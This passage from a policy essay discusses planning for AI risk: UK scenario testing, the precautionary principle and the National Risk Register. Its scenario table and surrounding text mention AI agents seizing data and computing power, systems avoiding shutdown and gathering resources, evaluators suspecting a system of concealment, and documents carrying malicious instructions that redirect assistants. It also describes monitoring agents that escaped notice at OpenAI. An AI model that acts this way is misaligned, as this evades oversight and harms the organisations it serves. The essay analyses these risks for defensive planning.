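The dilemma is less severe for measures that governments can easily undo. A reporting rule that expires after two years unless parliament renews it does little lasting damage if it proves useless, whereas a permanent licensing system gives staff and companies an interest in keeping it. The dilemma also affects expert reviews. Bengio and colleagues covered evidence published before December 2025 and found that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their strict sense. The attack on Hugging Face came seven months after that cut-off. It does not contradict the finding, but a reader relying only on the review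 would not know about it.

### Testing a plan against Annex A's scenarios

Governments can test a plan against the five scenarios in the UK government's Annex A. The Government Office for Science gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. Its staff removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The staff left new government measures out of the narratives so that users could add their own and see what changed.

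The table gives one reading of how a plan that relied only on known defences would do in each scenario.

| Scenario for 2030 | Result with known defences only | What the plan lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Poor, because agents seize data and computing power as a side effect of ordinary tasks | Ways to detect and stop agents |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Good against attackers, but most of the harm comes from lost jobs and biased decisions | Retraining and checks on automated decisions |
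| AI "Wild West" | Right kind of defence, but too little of it for the amount of crime | Staff and automated enforcement |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | Unclear, because evaluators suspect that the system may be concealing things | Independent tests and a way to manage without the system |
| AI disappoints | Fairly good, because misuse continues but abilities improve slowly | Checks on inaccurate systems |

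The useful result is in the last column, because a measure that fills gaps in several rows is worth more than one that fills a gap in a single row. Independent testing of AI systems, for example, would help in at least four of the five scenarios. Counting the rows does not give the plan's chance of doing well, because the scenarios are not designed to be equally likely.

In the office's 2026 scenarios, a new risk can emerge without rapid progress. In "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028, but freely available systems become nearly as capable as the best commercial ones. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and avoid shutdown. A department that planned for new risks only in its fastest scenario would miss this possibility.

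The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists steps that the office recommends to departments, including testing a plan in every scenario, identifying changes that recur across scenarios, and deciding what to measure to find out which future is approaching. The last step supplies the indicators for an adaptive plan. But scenarios can give false comfort, since a plan that works in all five may still fail in a future that none of them describes.

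### Precaution and its costs

A government that wanted only to limit the worst outcome would choose full preparation in the regret example, because its highest cost is 40, compared with 45 for the mixture and 100 for known defences. Compared with the mixture, full preparation lowers the highest possible cost by 5 but costs 22 more if AI only amplifies existing risks.

This is close to what a strong version of the precautionary principle recommends. Strong versions require anyone who introduces a technology to show first that it is safe. The version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is more modest. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

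The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Restricting a technology usually creates risks too, so the principle, taken literally, forbids both the technology and the restriction. He suggested that it seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the dangers, usually the ones that come most easily to mind.

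The precautionary principle does not settle whether to restrict AI models that find software flaws, because there is a precautionary case on each side. Criminals can use these models to break into companies. But Mozilla used one to repair Firefox, and restrictions on commercial models hampered Hugging Face's own investigation.

Sunstein's criticism does not apply to the Rio version, which requires measures to be cost-effective. He also accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments count the cost of the precautions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed similar limits in 2006. He thought it reasonable to focus on the worst case if decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they would gain by taking the chance, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He also required the worst case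 to be realistic, which excludes the invented billion-unit harm.

Gardiner's conditions are useful because they distinguish between uses of AI. They come close to holding for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, since few people need it, an outbreak could be impossible to reverse, and the only randomised laboratory trial does not rule out a large effect. Vaccine researchers would lose something if developers withheld this help, but developers could give verified laboratories separate access. The conditions do not hold for help with finding software flaws, because defenders gain a great deal from it and organisations recover from most intrusions.

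### How the UK plans for national risks

The UK government has its own method for comparing floods, pandemics and attacks, and publishes the results in the National Risk Register, the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe each risk's reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. They consider the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious risks, because these can change much more quickly.

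This works well for hazards with a long record, but less well for new risks from AI. An AI agent that attacks a company by accident would presumably count as a non-malicious risk, so officials would judge it over five years rather than the two used for malicious risks, although AI changes at least as fast as criminals do. The different periods also make likelihood scores hard to compare. An accident with a 6% chance over five years falls in the 5% to 25% band, while an attack with the same yearly chance has about a 2.4% chance over two years and falls in the band below. Excluding highly unlikely extremes keeps plans affordable, but in the expected-harm example, an outcome with a 2% probability would still contribute more than everything else.

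A lack of evidence is an even more basic problem. The document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also lists insufficient evidence as an apparent reason to omit a risk. That is reasonable for a single risk, since officials cannot score something they know nothing about. But if they omit every new risk for this reason, the list will favour familiar dangers, whatever the true balance between old and new risks.

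The UK government deals with AI partly outside the Register. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) separately assesses 26 medium- and long-term risks. When an MP asked whether the next Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the minister Dan Jarvis did not say that it would. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's separate AI risk register included those scenarios. Someone in government is therefore considering them, but a hospital or water company that plans from the public Register may not be. None of the most significant risks named in the 2026 guide is an AI system outside human control. The guide describes AI as making cyber attacks faster, more efficient and open to more people, which is the amplification view.

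A House of Lords committee criticised the method before generative AI became widespread. It took evidence from 85 witnesses and saw a restricted version of the internal assessment. The committee concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the process was biased against unlikely but high-impact risks, and that it failed to account for chronic risks and for failures that spread from one system to another. It wanted the government to rely less on forecasting separate dangers and more on "generalised resilience", the ability to cope with and recover from many kinds of shock.

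The report's main example was Covid-19. The government had ranked a pandemic among the highest risks, but expected influenza. Opening a debate on the report, a member of the House of Lords (2023) recalled a forecast that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths, and said that some 211,000 people had died. The forecast was too low by a factor of more than 2,000 because planners had foreseen a pandemic but planned for the wrong kind. People who prepare only for stronger forms of today's AI crimes could make a similar mistake. In its response to the committee, the UK government agreed with the spirit of the report and accepted many of its recommendations.

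The Register has also changed, and its 2026 edition includes "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, with a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a catastrophic impact. Officials can plan for its effects, such as up to half the population falling ill, without knowing what the pathogen will be. They could write an AI scenario in the same way, in which a system of unknown design disables several essential services at once and keeps adapting as people try to stop it. They would not need to decide first whether a criminal, a hostile state or a training error had caused it.

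The Register's purpose already largely fits this approach. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the assessment aims to cover a representative range of risks rather than every risk, so that organisations can plan for consequences that many risks share. After the global IT outage of July 2024, the government added an entry for "digital resilience failure", which would cover some of the harm if one widely used AI model failed in many places. Planning by consequence does less for prevention, because measures that stop an accident usually depend on its cause.

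### Measures that help under every position

Limiting what any single account, program or AI assistant can do is one measure worth having whether AI mainly strengthens familiar threats, creates new ones, changes the kind of risk through speed and scale, or adds less harm than people fear. If an assistant can read invoices but cannot pay them, it does little damage when a thief steals its password, when malicious instructions in a document redirect it, or when it pursues its task in a way nobody intended. Such limits also slow attacks that would otherwise spread faster than staff can react. They protect against ordinary fraud too, so they are useful even if AI adds very little harm. However, they slow work down, which gives organisations an incentive to remove them.

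Tested backups, spare capacity and procedures that work without AI are similarly useful. A hospital that can assess patients on paper for a week can survive ransomware, a faulty model or a flood. It has to practise doing so, because staff who have relied on a system for years may no longer know how to manage without it.

Better measurement would help everyone, including those who think the danger is exaggerated. Governments could require companies to report serious incidents promptly and could pay investigators to examine a random sample of frauds and intrusions for signs that AI was used. Company reports alone would not be enough because companies may not notice their own incidents. The sample should show if the sceptics are right, and the government could then spend the money elsewhere. These measures would also give investigators a better chance of noticing any new kinds of attack before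 they become common.

The case for monitoring AI agents and being able to stop them quickly is almost as general. Ordinary security monitoring finally alerted OpenAI to what its agents were doing, and its records of who accessed what, and when, would also help catch a human intruder. Software that reads an agent's written reasoning is more specialised, and a company that hardly uses agents would gain little from it.

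Other measures are worthwhile only if a particular view is right. A long halt to training advanced models could prevent great harm if a permanent loss of control is a realistic prospect, but it would do little about criminals who use existing models, and it would delay better tools for defenders. Extra fraud investigators are valuable if AI mainly amplifies crime, but they would not have helped Hugging Face. A government can still choose such measures, but to justify them it needs to judge how likely each view is to be right.

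Most of the measures that help whichever position is right limit damage or speed up recovery. They do much less about irreversible harm. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but no one can recall a released pathogen or a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments have to prevent those harms, so they must decide what prevention is worth before any incidents have occurred.
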